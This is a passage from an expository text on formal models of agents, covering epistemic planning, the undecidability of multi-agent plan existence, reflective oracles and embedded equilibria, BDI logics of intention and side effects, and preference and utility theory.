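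Standard STIT models also assume that agents' choices are independent, so that every combination of choices is possible. Two copies of a deterministic program that receive the same input violate this assumption, because they can't choose differently.

### Actions that change what others believe

Some actions matter because of what other agents will believe afterwards. In Bolander's main example, a father has to collect his daughter's birthday present from the post office and wrap it without her finding out that he has it. If she is at home, he has to wrap it before he returns. To work this out, a planner must represent what each agent believes as well as where things are. This kind of planning is called *epistemic planning*.

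An *epistemic model* is a set of states with links between them for each agent. A link from state s to state t for Bob means that if s were actual, Bob would consider t possible. He believes whatever is true in every state his links lead to from the actual state. Logicians call these states worlds, but each describes only one moment.

An *event model* represents an action in the same way. Its members are events, the things that may be happening. Each event has a precondition and may have a postcondition that changes some facts. A link for Bob from event e to event f means that if e happened, he would think f might have happened.

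The *product update* combines the two models to predict the result:

1. Pair each state s with each event e whose precondition is true in s. Each pair (s, e) is a new state.
2. Give an agent a link from (s, e) to (t, f) exactly when it has a link from s to t and a link from e to f.
3. Keep the facts of s in (s, e), apart from any that e's postcondition changes.

Suppose Anne and Bob sit in front of a covered coin that shows heads. Neither knows which side is up, and each knows that the other doesn't know. The epistemic model has two states, heads and tails, and in each state both agents consider both states possible. Anne then looks at the coin while Bob's back is turned, and he suspects nothing.

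The event model has three events: Anne sees heads, which requires the coin to show heads; Anne sees tails, which requires tails; and nothing happens, which has no precondition. No event changes the coin. Anne's links lead from each event only to itself, because she knows what she is doing and seeing. Bob's links lead from every event to "nothing happens".

Two states and three events make six pairs. The preconditions exclude two of these, which leaves four new states.

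| State after the look | Anne considers possible | Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anne saw heads (actual) | 1 | 3 and 4 |
| 2. Anne saw tails | 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 3. No look, heads | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4. No look, tails | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |

In state 1, Anne knows that the coin shows heads. Bob considers states 3 and 4 possible, and in both Anne doesn't know how the coin landed. He therefore wrongly believes that she doesn't know.

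Different links for Bob would represent a different action. If he saw Anne look but didn't see the coin, the event model would contain only the two events in which she looks, and his links would connect each event to both. He would then know that she knows how the coin landed, but he wouldn't know how it landed himself. If he thought she might have looked, his links would connect all three events to one another, and he wouldn't know whether she knew.

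As with checking the lock on the high-security door, Anne can't predict which state will result from looking, only that she will then know which it is. Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, represent this by including both states 1 and 2 as possible results, with no link between them.

Bolander and Andersen also model the Sally-Ann test, which psychologists use to check whether young children understand that others can have different beliefs. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and while she is away, Ann moves it to a box. In Bolander and Andersen's version, everyone knows that Ann might do this, so Sally becomes unsure where the marble is. Their models allow only knowledge, so an agent always considers the actual state possible. For Sally to be wrongly convinced that the marble is still in the basket, her links would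 have to leave out the actual state, as Bob's do.

False beliefs cause problems when an agent learns the truth. If Anne tells Bob that she knows how the coin landed, this removes states 3 and 4, in which she doesn't know. Bob's links led only to those states, so he has no possible states left and, by the definition above, believes everything, including contradictions. Son and Baral's rules for sensing had the same weakness. Bolander and Andersen acknowledge that planning with beliefs would also need a method for revising them.

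### When no algorithm can decide whether a plan exists

With one agent, epistemic planning is much like planning with belief states. If there are finitely many features, there are finitely many belief states, so a planner can search them all. With two or more agents, there can be infinitely many epistemic models, because agents can have beliefs about each other's beliefs, to any depth.

*DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the coordinated attack problem. (DEL is dynamic epistemic logic, the logic of event models.) Two generals will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. The first general decides to attack at dawn and sends the messenger. If the messenger arrives, the second general learns the plan, but the first general doesn't know that he has learned it. The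 second general can send the messenger back to confirm, but then he doesn't know whether the confirmation has arrived.

Every successful message adds one state to the epistemic model and one level to what the generals know about each other's knowledge. After n messages, the model has n + 2 states. The plan never becomes *common knowledge*, which would require both generals to know it, both to know that both know it, and so on without end.

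Bolander and Andersen used this kind of growth to prove that epistemic planning with several agents is undecidable. They showed how to translate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, into a planning problem. The epistemic model has one state for each cell of the tape that isn't blank. Links for two agents alternate along the tape, which distinguishes each cell's left neighbour from its right. A single agent's links couldn't do this, because knowledge links would connect every cell to every other.

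Each action represents one step of the machine. One event leaves distant cells unchanged, another rewrites the current cell, and others move the reading head to the next cell, adding a new one if the tape has run out. A precondition about knowledge identifies the next cell as the one where the head is absent but a certain agent considers it possible that the head is present.

The goal is for the machine to stop at any position on the tape, so a plan exists exactly when the machine eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every machine, so no algorithm can determine, for every epistemic planning problem, whether a plan exists. A planner that tries all plans in order of length will find one if it exists, but otherwise may search forever. Bolander and Andersen point out that this may be tolerable in practice, since an agent would usually stop its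 planner after a reasonable time anyway.

Researchers have looked for restrictions that make the problem decidable again. Many of these restrictions limit the *modal depth* of the formulas, which is how deeply statements about knowledge are nested. "The coin shows heads" has depth 0, "Anne knows that it shows heads" has depth 1, and "Bob knows that Anne knows that it shows heads" has depth 2.

| Preconditions | Changes to facts | Whether a plan exists |
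|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | None | Decidable |
| Depth 0 | Allowed, with conditions of depth 0 | Decidable |
| Depth up to 1 | Allowed, with conditions of depth 0 | Undecidable |
| Depth up to 2 | None | Undecidable |
| Depth up to 1 | None | Undecidable, according to a 2026 preprint |

The coordinated attack is in the second row, so a problem can have infinitely many epistemic models and still be decidable. The secret look at the coin is in the first row. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber, in *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning*, placed problems of this kind in EXPSPACE. Bolander reports a later proof that they are PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning with a known start and predictable actions.

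The last row was the one case that Bolander and colleagues left open in 2020. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) proves it undecidable by translating a known undecidable puzzle into it. The puzzle is to decide whether dominoes from a given set, each with a string of 0s and 1s on the top and another on the bottom, can be placed in a row, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom of the row read the same. In the planning problem, the agent first builds a row by adding dominoes, which creates two chains of states. It then removes matching symbols from the ends of both chains and succeeds if nothing remains. The proof covers any case with at least two agents, and also a single agent that can fail to know something without knowing that it doesn't know it.

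Another way to restore decidability is to stop the epistemic model from growing. Public announcements do this because they only remove states. Bolander and colleagues give an example in which Anne has an even number, Bill has an odd one, and both know that the numbers are consecutive and lie between 0 and 6. Anne has 2 and Bill has 1. Anne says she doesn't know Bill's number, so hers can't be 0 or 6. Bill now knows that she has 2, and says he knows her number. If he had 3, he would still be unsure whether she had 2 or 4, so Anne can conclude that he has 1. The preconditions here have depth 1, but the model shrinks from six states to four and then to two.

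*A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) restricts the logic of knowledge instead of the formulas, and finds that only some of these restrictions restore decidability. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019) adds opponents, so a plan becomes a strategy in a game. It extends decidability results to this setting when all the actions' conditions have depth 0.

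### Planners that model planners

Event models represent what other agents believe, but the planner may also need to predict what they will choose. In one of Bolander's examples, the father phones a post office employee and tells her only that he wants his present. If she shares his goal, she will model his plan, realise that he needs to know where the present is, and tell him.

If both agents model each other, the reasoning may never end. In the game with A and B, a planner that intends to play A should expect R, so it should play B. But then it should expect L, so it should play A. It could stop after a fixed number of steps, but that assumes the other agent reasons one step less. Meulemans and colleagues find a similar flaw in learning algorithms that account for how other agents learn, since these often implicitly assume that the others don't do the same.

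Another approach is to learn from experience. A Bayesian planner starts with a set of hypotheses about its personal environment, including the others' policies. It gives each hypothesis ν a weight w(ν), and predicts with the weighted average

ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν(h)

where ν(h) is the probability that ν gives to the history h, given the planner's own actions. The planner has a *grain of truth* if the true environment μ is among its hypotheses and has positive weight. Then ξ(h) is never less than w(μ) · μ(h). David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this is enough for the planner's predictions to converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1. The other agents can go on learning and changing, as long as the true hypothesis describes how they do so. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if all the players of a repeated game have a grain of truth and respond optimally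 to their beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

The *grain-of-truth problem* is the difficulty of giving every agent a set of hypotheses that includes the other agents' actual policies. Suppose each of two agents considers all programs up to a certain size that answer within a second. To find its best policy, an agent has to weigh all these programs, which takes much longer than a second. Its policy is therefore missing from the other agent's hypotheses, unless a simpler program happens to behave the same way. Adding this policy to the other agent's hypotheses changes that agent's best policy, which may now be missing from the first agent's hypotheses. Adding that one changes the first agent's policy again. A solution needs a set of hypotheses that already contains the policies of the agents that reason with it.

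In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective oracles*, an important tool for reasoning about outcomes that depend on other agents. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about whether a program will give a certain output with probability greater than p, even if that program can consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

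The game with A and B shows why the randomness helps. Suppose the planner asks the oracle whether the other agent will play L with probability above 2/3, and plays A if the answer is yes and B if it is no. The other agent asks whether the planner will play A with probability above 1/2, and plays R if the answer is yes and L if it is no. If L had a probability above 2/3, the planner would always play A, so the other agent would always play R, contradicting the assumption. If L had a probability below 2/3, the planner would always play B, so the other agent would always play L, which is also a contradiction. L must therefore have a probability of exactly 2/3, and A of exactly 1/2. The oracle answers both questions at random, with the probabilities that make the agents play this equilibrium. No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, but such oracles provably exist.

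Meulemans and colleagues credit Jan Leike and co-authors (2016) and Cole Wyeth and co-authors (2025) with solving the grain-of-truth problem for agents that leave themselves out of their own models. Meulemans and colleagues extend the solution to embedded agents. Each of their agents forms hypotheses about whole universes, including itself, so it predicts its own actions and observations. Its action can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

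Suppose a planner plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while an agent that defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If the copy's choice is independent of the planner's, defecting always gives the higher expected payoff. If the two choices match with probability r, whichever the planner makes, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3r and defecting has one of r + 5(1 − r). Cooperating is then better when r is above 5/7, as it is for exact copies, where r is 1. A planner that cooperates for this reason is applying the evidential rule, as one-boxers do in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist would still defect.

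Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a grain of truth approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are related to the other agents' choices. Under further conditions, the agents approach an *embedded equilibrium*, which accounts for how similar they really are.

The second part constructs agents for which the assumption is true. Their hypotheses include all computable universes, with more weight on simpler ones. To make this possible, Meulemans and colleagues define a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can make predictions about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They prove that it exists and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles. They also prove that, with this weighting, an agent always treats its own policy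 as carrying some information about its environment. Universes with similar agents get more weight because the same piece of program can be used for several agents, which makes the universe's description shorter.

These agents are idealised, and proving that the predictor exists doesn't provide a program anyone could run. The preference for simple universes only gives an agent a starting assumption that others resemble it, which may be wrong about a particular opponent. Its predictions are shown to converge only on the histories that the agents' actual policies produce, so two agents that always defect could predict each other perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if one of them cooperated.

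## Goals as conditions on possible worlds

An agent with a goal divides possible outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones. We can therefore treat a goal as the set of all states, or all histories, that meet it. For example, the coffee robot's model has 64 states, and Sam doesn't want coffee in 32 of them. If the robot's goal is that Sam should no longer want coffee, the goal is the set of those 32 states.

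A set of final states is enough to express a goal if only the result matters. But a parcel that gets soaked in the yard may dry out before it reaches the office, so no set of final states can express the goal of keeping it dry on the way. To express that goal, the planner needs a set of histories, or an extra feature in each state that records whether the parcel has ever been wet.

### Reaching, maintaining and ordering

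Temporal logic can specify sets of histories compactly. In *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence, the study of systems with several agents), Fp means that p is true now or at some later moment on a path. Gp means that p is true from now on, and p U q means that q becomes true at some moment and p is true until then.

| What the goal requires | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
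| Reaching | F delivered | The parcel gets to the office at some point |
| Maintaining | G dry | The parcel is dry at every moment |
| Reaching in order | F(delivered ∧ F charger) | The parcel gets to the office, and the robot is at its charger then or later |
| Waiting | ¬push U checked | The robot checks the lock and doesn't push the door before that |

The formula for reaching two goals in order is stronger than "F delivered ∧ F charger". A robot that starts at its charger satisfies "F charger" before it moves, so it could satisfy the weaker formula by delivering the parcel and staying at the office. In the logic of *Formal Methods in DAI*, an agent that intends p and intends q also intends to achieve both, but in no particular order, so anyone who wants a particular order has to write it into the formula.

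A robot with a goal such as delivering a parcel can know when it has succeeded. Until then, it can't know that it has failed unless something has made delivery impossible, because the parcel may still arrive later. A maintenance goal, such as keeping the parcel dry, fails the first time the parcel gets wet, but the robot can't know that it has succeeded for good while the parcel could still get wet. If either kind of goal has a deadline, the robot will know by then whether it has succeeded.

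Logicians also define "until" differently. Rao and Georgeff count "p until q" as true if p stays true forever and q never happens. Under their definition, a robot that never goes near the door satisfies the last formula without checking anything.

### Worlds an agent has chosen

Rao and Georgeff reserve the word "goal" for desires that the agent has chosen, that are consistent, and that it believes it can achieve. Desires in general can conflict with each other, and an agent can desire something it doesn't believe will happen. *Formal Methods in DAI* describes a man who desires to win the lottery and intends to buy a ticket, but doesn't believe he will ever win.

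*BDI logics* (for belief, desire and intention) formalise the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a strong desire. An agent with limited time can't constantly reconsider everything, so it settles on a partial plan, fills in the details later, and ignores options that conflict with it. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) gives the example of someone who decides in autumn to visit Paris in spring. Later he decides to go by train rather than plane, and later still which train to take.

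Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, define intention in terms of belief and choice. The agent's beliefs leave open a set of worlds, each of them a single line of events, and the agent chooses some of these. It has a goal if the goal is true in every world it has chosen. Meyer and colleagues give a slightly simplified version of the steps from there to intention:

- An agent has an *achievement goal* that p if it has the goal that p will be true at some point and believes that p is false now.
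- The achievement goal is *persistent* if the agent will keep it until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.
- The agent *intends* p if p is a persistent goal and it believes that it can achieve p by an action of its own.

The original definition also lets an agent drop a persistent goal for some other good reason. For instance, a student who has forgotten his key plans to climb his dormitory wall, but gives up the plan when another student opens the door.

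Because the agent chooses only among worlds it believes possible, it can't have a goal that it believes will never come true. But everything the agent believes holds in all those worlds, including the ones it chooses, so every belief becomes a goal. Someone who believes the sun will rise tomorrow has the goal that it will rise. The last step of the definition should at least stop her from intending it, since she doesn't think she can make the sun rise.

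### The dentist and the two bombers

That step doesn't help with the side effects of the agent's own actions. Suppose a woman has the goal of getting a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt. Every world she has chosen includes the filling, and fillings hurt in every world she believes possible, so every world she has chosen includes pain. She isn't in pain yet, and her own action will lead to it, so it looks as if she intends the pain. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) call this the side-effect or "package deal" problem.

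Cohen and Levesque's answer relies on persistence. Suppose the woman hears about a new anaesthetic before her appointment. Some of her chosen worlds now contain a painless filling, so pain is no longer one of her goals, although it has neither happened nor become impossible. It was therefore never a persistent goal, and she never intended it. Rao and Georgeff object that this answer works only if she changes her mind. If she always believes that fillings hurt, she intends the pain. Under this definition, whether she intends it today can depend on what she hears about anaesthetics tomorrow, which is hard to accept.

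Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* sets out Bratman's best-known illustration of the problem, in which two pilots both want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children to terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, and knows that this will kill the children too. In every world either pilot has chosen, the enemy is weaker and the children are dead. If a goal is whatever is true in all the chosen worlds, both pilots have the goal that the children die.

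The pilots' planning differs, however. According to *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, an action at least partly fails if an intended effect doesn't occur, but its success doesn't depend on whether a foreseen side effect occurs. If someone evacuated the children the night before, Terror Bomber's raid fails and Strategic Bomber's succeeds. Terror Bomber also has a reason to find out when the school is full, and he can't consistently plan another operation that would cause an evacuation, though Strategic Bomber can. A list of what is true in the chosen worlds omits these differences because it doesn't record how each plan is supposed to work.

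Philosophers mostly discuss the bombers in connection with the principle of double effect, which says that it is sometimes permissible to knowingly cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to cause it as a means. Bratman, in a passage that Information Philosopher quotes, remarks that one can accept the distinction in psychology without believing that it carries so much moral weight. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, argues that the example is too underspecified to support the principle, since the pilots' circumstances may differ as well as their intentions.

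### Pruning the trees

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude, not one defined in terms of the others. Their agent has separate sets of belief-accessible, goal-accessible and intention-accessible worlds, and each world is a time tree. Removing the branches the agent doesn't want from a belief tree gives a goal tree, and then removing those it isn't committed to gives an intention tree. Each pruned tree is a *sub-world* of the original, with fewer paths but the same facts at every remaining moment.

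They call their main requirement *strong realism*:

- for every belief tree, some goal tree is a sub-world of it
- for every goal tree, some intention tree is a sub-world of it

This means an agent can't have the goal of keeping an option open unless it believes it has the option, because any path in the goal tree is also in the belief tree. But the requirement doesn't apply in reverse, so the agent may have goal trees that aren't part of any belief tree, and these trees block the side effect.

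| Tree | Paths |
|---|---|
| Belief tree | Go to the dentist: filling and pain. Stay at home: no filling and no pain |
| Goal tree 1, a sub-world of the belief tree | Go to the dentist: filling and pain |
| Goal tree 2, not part of any belief tree | Go to the dentist: filling and no pain |

The filling is in both goal trees, so it is a goal, but the pain is in only one, so it isn't. The woman still believes that the filling will hurt and can plan for it, for example by bringing a strong painkiller.

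Pruning alone wouldn't give this result. If every path with a filling has pain in the belief tree, the same is true of any tree made by cutting branches from it. The result depends on someone having added goal tree 2, which the woman believes to be impossible, to the model. One could equally add a goal tree in which her tooth gets better without a visit to the dentist, and then the visit would no longer be a goal either, even though it is her means. The logic therefore allows an agent to have a goal without having its side effects as goals, but it doesn't distinguish side effects from means.

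Logicians have tried several other conditions on beliefs and goals. Meyer and colleagues describe a weaker one, due to David Sadek, which requires only that the chosen worlds and the believed worlds overlap. (They use "strong realism" for Cohen and Levesque's condition, which Rao and Georgeff call "realism".) When Rao and Georgeff discuss Phil, the politician who may run for the Senate, they make their own condition stricter by applying it in both directions. This excludes goal tree 2, so the pain becomes a goal again. They acknowledge that these conditions are very strong and can be relaxed.

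| Condition | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Every chosen world is a believed world | The agent pursues only futures it believes possible | Everything it believes becomes a goal |
| At least one chosen world is a believed world | Beliefs need not become goals, and no goal contradicts a belief | Some chosen worlds may be ones the agent believes impossible |
| Every belief tree contains a goal tree | The agent believes it has the options it wants, and side effects need not be goals | Some goal trees may be ones the agent believes impossible |
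| The same, and every goal tree lies within a belief tree | Every goal tree is a selection from options the agent believes it has | Inevitable side effects become goals |

Bratman's asymmetry thesis holds that it is irrational to intend something while believing that one won't do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing that one will. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, conclude that Cohen and Levesque capture some aspects of the thesis but don't solve all the side-effect problems. Rao and Georgeff's own logic solves those problems but captures only a weak form of the thesis. In their logic, an agent that intends p has to believe that p happens on some path. Nothing in the trees marks the path that events will actually take, so the agent can't have a belief about whether p will happen. *Formal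 Methods in DAI* lets the agent have such a belief by marking one path from each moment as the real one.

In all these logics, anything that follows logically from a goal is still a goal too. A woman whose goal is to have her tooth filled also has the goal of either having her tooth filled or catching a cold, because one or the other happens in every world where her tooth is filled. A planner can avoid this by storing an explicit list of its intentions, but *Formal Methods in DAI* notes that such lists don't naturally support reasoning from one attitude to another.

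### When to give up a goal

An intention is useful only if the agent keeps it for a while. Rao and Georgeff define three degrees of commitment to achieving p:

- A *blindly committed* agent keeps the intention until it believes p.
- A *single-minded* agent also drops it if it no longer believes that p is an option.
- An *open-minded* agent drops it if it believes p or if p is no longer one of its goals.

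Rao and Georgeff add an axiom that no agent keeps an intention forever, and prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded. The proof is short, since the agent has to drop the intention at some point and can do so only once it believes this. It doesn't use any facts about what the agent does, and Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that the result is the same whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They then prove versions for agents that do.

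Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, reports a similar objection by Munindar Singh to a theorem of Cohen and Levesque. Singh argued that the theorem implies that an agent's goals come about even if it doesn't try to achieve them. He also showed that their agent can't intend to do the same thing twice in a row, because it can have a persistent goal only for something it believes to be false, and it has just seen itself do the action.

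An agent that persists and acts on its intentions may still fail if it doesn't know which of its actions will work, as with the high-security door.

Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin point out that an agent can drop a goal as achieved only if it believes it has achieved the goal. As Meyer and colleagues describe their proposal, Herzig and Longin therefore replace the goal that p will be true with the goal that the agent will believe p. Under this definition, a general who is sure he will never learn whether his message arrived can't have its arrival as an achievement goal. This seems too strict. People plant trees for great-grandchildren they will never meet, and their goal is that the trees will grow, not that they will believe the trees have grown.

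### Phil's poll

Phil's decision shows how an agent can get from goals and payoffs to an intention. As before, his House seat is worth 200 to him, a Senate seat 300 and a lost Senate race 100, and he can commission a poll first. He believes he could retire but doesn't want to, so retirement is an option in his belief trees but not in his goal trees.

There are four trees of each kind, because the poll result may be yes or no and he may win or lose if he runs for the Senate. Rao and Georgeff assign a probability of 0.42 to a yes. The figures below agree with that total, but the division into winning and losing is only illustrative.

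| Poll | Would win | Would lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| No | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Without a poll, running for the Senate is worth 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 100 = 180, so he should keep his House seat. With a poll, the Senate is worth

- after a yes: (0.24 × 300 + 0.18 × 100) / 0.42 ≈ 214
- after a no: (0.16 × 300 + 0.42 × 100) / 0.58 ≈ 155

He should run for the Senate after a yes and for the House after a no. This plan is worth 0.24 × 300 + 0.18 × 100 + 0.58 × 200 = 206, so he should commission the poll if it costs him less than 6.

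When Phil prunes his goal trees, he has to treat the two "yes" trees alike, because he can't tell them apart when he makes his choice. If he kept the best path in each tree separately, he would run for the Senate in exactly the cases where he would win. That would be worth 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 200 = 240, but he doesn't have the information to do it.

If Phil maximises expected value, he forms a conditional intention. To find the value of the poll, he has to work out the best action after each answer and average the resulting values over both answers, so his plan covers both cases. Under maximin, he intends to run for the House whatever the answer, since the worst result in the Senate race is 100 either way.

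Rao and Georgeff say that maximin yields unconditional intentions in general, because their procedure follows only the lowest-value branch at each chance event. This can give strange results. If the poll were infallible, Phil could be certain of 300 after a yes and would settle for 200 after a no. The procedure follows only the "no" branch, so it has him run for the House even after a yes. A plan to run for the Senate after a yes would be just as good in the worst case and better otherwise. The unconditional intention therefore comes from how they define the procedure, and a cautious agent need not have one.

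If an earlier intention had committed Phil to the Senate race, his tree would have no House branch. The poll would then be useless, because neither answer could change what he did. He would save the effort of deliberating, but on these figures his prospects would be worth 180 instead of 206.

### Other things equal, and in given circumstances

Phil's payoffs rank every path in his trees, but people usually state their preferences less completely. A customer may say she would rather have her parcel dry than wet, without meaning that she would accept any delay to keep it dry. In *The Logic of Preference* (1963), Georg Henrik von Wright analysed such statements as comparisons that hold other things equal. On this analysis, someone prefers p to q if she ranks the state with p and not q above the state with q and not p, however the other features are fixed. Someone who prefers p to its absence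 ranks the state with p higher whenever everything else is the same.

Suppose that, other things being equal, the customer prefers a dry parcel to a wet one and an on-time parcel to a late one. Then a dry parcel on time is best and a wet, late one is worst. But her preferences don't determine whether a dry, late parcel is better than a wet one on time, because these differ in both features and each preference only compares parcels that differ in one.

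The dentist's patient can likewise prefer a filling to no filling, other things being equal, and no pain to pain, other things being equal. These preferences are consistent even if she can't satisfy both, and she would still rather avoid the pain although every course she would choose includes it. The bombers are a harder case, because Terror Bomber wants the children's deaths only for their effect on the enemy, and with that effect held fixed he may not care whether they die. So this kind of preference can separate ends from other consequences, but not means from side effects.

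The comparison also depends on which other features are held fixed. Suppose someone prefers the left lamp on in the two-lamp example from the earlier discussion of least change. If she holds the right lamp fixed, she compares both lamps on with only the right lamp on, but if she holds fixed whether the lamps match, she compares both on with both off.

Other preferences apply only in certain circumstances, such as wanting the parcel covered if it rains. In 1994, Craig Boutilier proposed a logic in which q is preferred given p if q is true in the best worlds where p is true. This definition has the same form as the nearest-world account of conditionals, with "best" in place of "nearest". Further information can reverse such a preference without contradiction. The customer may want the parcel covered if it rains, but not if it rains and the whole route is under a roof.

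However, the best worlds may be unlikely, as the parcel robot's would be if the door were usually locked. Boutilier therefore added a separate ranking of worlds by how normal they are, and showed how to express rules such as maximin in his logic.

In 2004, Boutilier and four colleagues combined circumstances with the other-things-equal reading in *CP-nets*, diagrams that show which features a preference depends on. Suppose a customer prefers a morning delivery to an afternoon one, other things equal. In the morning she prefers the front door, and in the afternoon the back door. These three statements give a complete ranking of the four possibilities:

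morning, front > morning, back > afternoon, back > afternoon, front

A morning delivery at the wrong door is therefore better than an afternoon delivery at the right one, although she never said so directly.

A complete ranking of outcomes may not be enough to choose an action when the outcome is uncertain. If Phil's House seat were worth 220 instead of 200, he would still rank winning the Senate race first, keeping his House seat second and losing the Senate race last. But the expected value of running for the Senate after a yes from the poll would be only 214, so he would keep his House seat whatever the poll result.

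## What a utility function measures

The figures of 200 and 220 for Phil's House seat describe which gambles he would take. With a Senate win worth 300 and a loss worth 100, he should run when his chance of winning is above 0.5 if the House seat is worth 200, and above 0.6 if it is worth 220.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such numbers exist for any agent whose preferences meet four conditions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the theorem for *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness), and its preferences must not run in a circle (transitivity). Small changes in probability must not cause abrupt reversals (continuity). Mixing two lotteries in the same proportion with the same third lottery must not change which one the agent prefers (independence). If the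 agent meets these conditions, there is a function *u* on outcomes such that it prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected *u*. Only the zero and the unit of *u* are arbitrary, so Phil's 300, 200 and 100 could also be 2, 1 and 0.

The theorem doesn't specify what an outcome is. The parcel robot could rate where things end up, the whole course of events, its sensor readings, or its own actions. Whichever it chooses, it can't tell some futures apart.

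| What utility rates | Two futures that get the same score |
|---|---|
| Final states | The parcel stays dry all the way; it gets soaked and dries out before it arrives |
| Whole histories | A vase inside the parcel arrives whole; it arrives broken, and the robot's model has no feature for the contents |
| Observations | The parcel is dry; it is wet, but a faulty sensor reports that it is dry |
| The robot's own actions | The robot pushes the door and it opens; the robot pushes and the door stays shut |

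*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives examples of several kinds of agent. One that wants as many paperclips as possible rates states of its environment. One that wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality rates its observations, and one that cares only about twitching rates its actions. An agent could also rate its own internal states, if it cared only about inner peace. People often rate more than one of these things. Someone who tries to do as much good as she can but refuses to lie rates both the state of the world and her own actions.

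A history contains states, actions and observations, so a utility function over histories can express any of the other preferences in the table. However, it may need a very large number of ratings.

### Adding up the parts

Even ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 states to rate. If the value function is *additive*, meaning that each feature contributes to the total separately, 20 numbers are enough, two for each feature. The lecture notes *Separability* use the example of someone looking for a flat who cares only about size, location and price. If she assigns 1 to a size of 40 square metres, 2 to a central location and −1 to a rent of £500, a flat with all three has a value of 2.

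A pair of gloves is an exception. Suppose that on a cold day having both gloves is worth 10 to someone, and having one glove or none is worth 0. If value were a sum over the gloves, the values of "both gloves" and "no gloves" would add up to the same total as the values of "only the left" and "only the right", because each pair of situations includes each glove once. But the first total is 10 and the second is 0.

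Preferences are *weakly separable* if the ranking of two options that differ in one feature never depends on the features they share. Preferences about gloves are not weakly separable, because a left glove is an improvement only for someone who has the matching right glove. A preference for equality isn't either. Someone who wants four friends to be equally happy may prefer happiness levels of (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8), but (8, 8, 8, 8) to (8, 8, 8, 2). Whether they prefer a level of 8 or 2 for the fourth friend depends on the levels of the other three.

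*Strong* separability requires the same when options differ in several features at once. Suppose the flat-hunter prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 by the beach when both cost £500, but reverses this when both cost £400. Her preferences may still be weakly separable, but they aren't strongly separable. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that a complete and transitive ranking over at least three features has an additive representation exactly when it is strongly separable. (Infinitely many combinations may require a further technical condition.)

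Debreu's theorem is about rankings, and a ranking may not show that the value of one part of an outcome depends on another. That dependence matters under uncertainty. If a single glove is worth 1 and a pair is worth 10, the ranking is both gloves, then either one, then neither. The ranking would be the same if each glove added 1. But an agent with that additive utility would be indifferent between a coin toss for both gloves or none and a coin toss for the left glove or the right. With the original numbers, the first toss is worth 5 and the second is worth 1.

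*Separability* suggests treating such a failure as a sign that we chose the wrong features. The person basically wants warm hands, and "has a pair of gloves" is closer to that than either glove is. This seems right for gloves, but we have to limit which features we allow. If we allow one for every combination of circumstances, every utility function is a sum, and calling one additive is uninformative.

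Moments in time can take the place of features. Suppose an agent's preferences over days are strongly separable and also *stationary*, which means that putting the same extra day at the start of two futures never changes which one is better. Then its utility has the form

V = v(day 1) + δ · v(day 2) + δ² · v(day 3) + …

where v rates a single day and δ sets how much less each later day counts. The discounted rewards in the tiger problem have this form. It doesn't suit someone who enjoys a glass of wine now and then, because the value of wine on Tuesday depends on whether she had some on Monday. Nor does it suit a customer who rejects any parcel that has ever been wet, since the first wet moment ruins everything and the second does no further harm. The extra feature mentioned earlier, which records whether the parcel has ever been wet, fixes this by carrying the relevant part of the past into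 the present state.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Suppose a robot pushes every locked door three times, turns round and goes home. Give utility 1 to every history in which it does exactly this and 0 to all others. The robot is now maximising its expected utility. The same recipe works for any policy π:

u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

Following π yields a utility of 1 for certain, which is the maximum, so saying that an agent maximises some utility function over histories rules out no behaviour. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* uses a similar construction to show that an agent built to carry out a given decision rule behaves just like one that gets utility for pairing the right action with each of its internal states.

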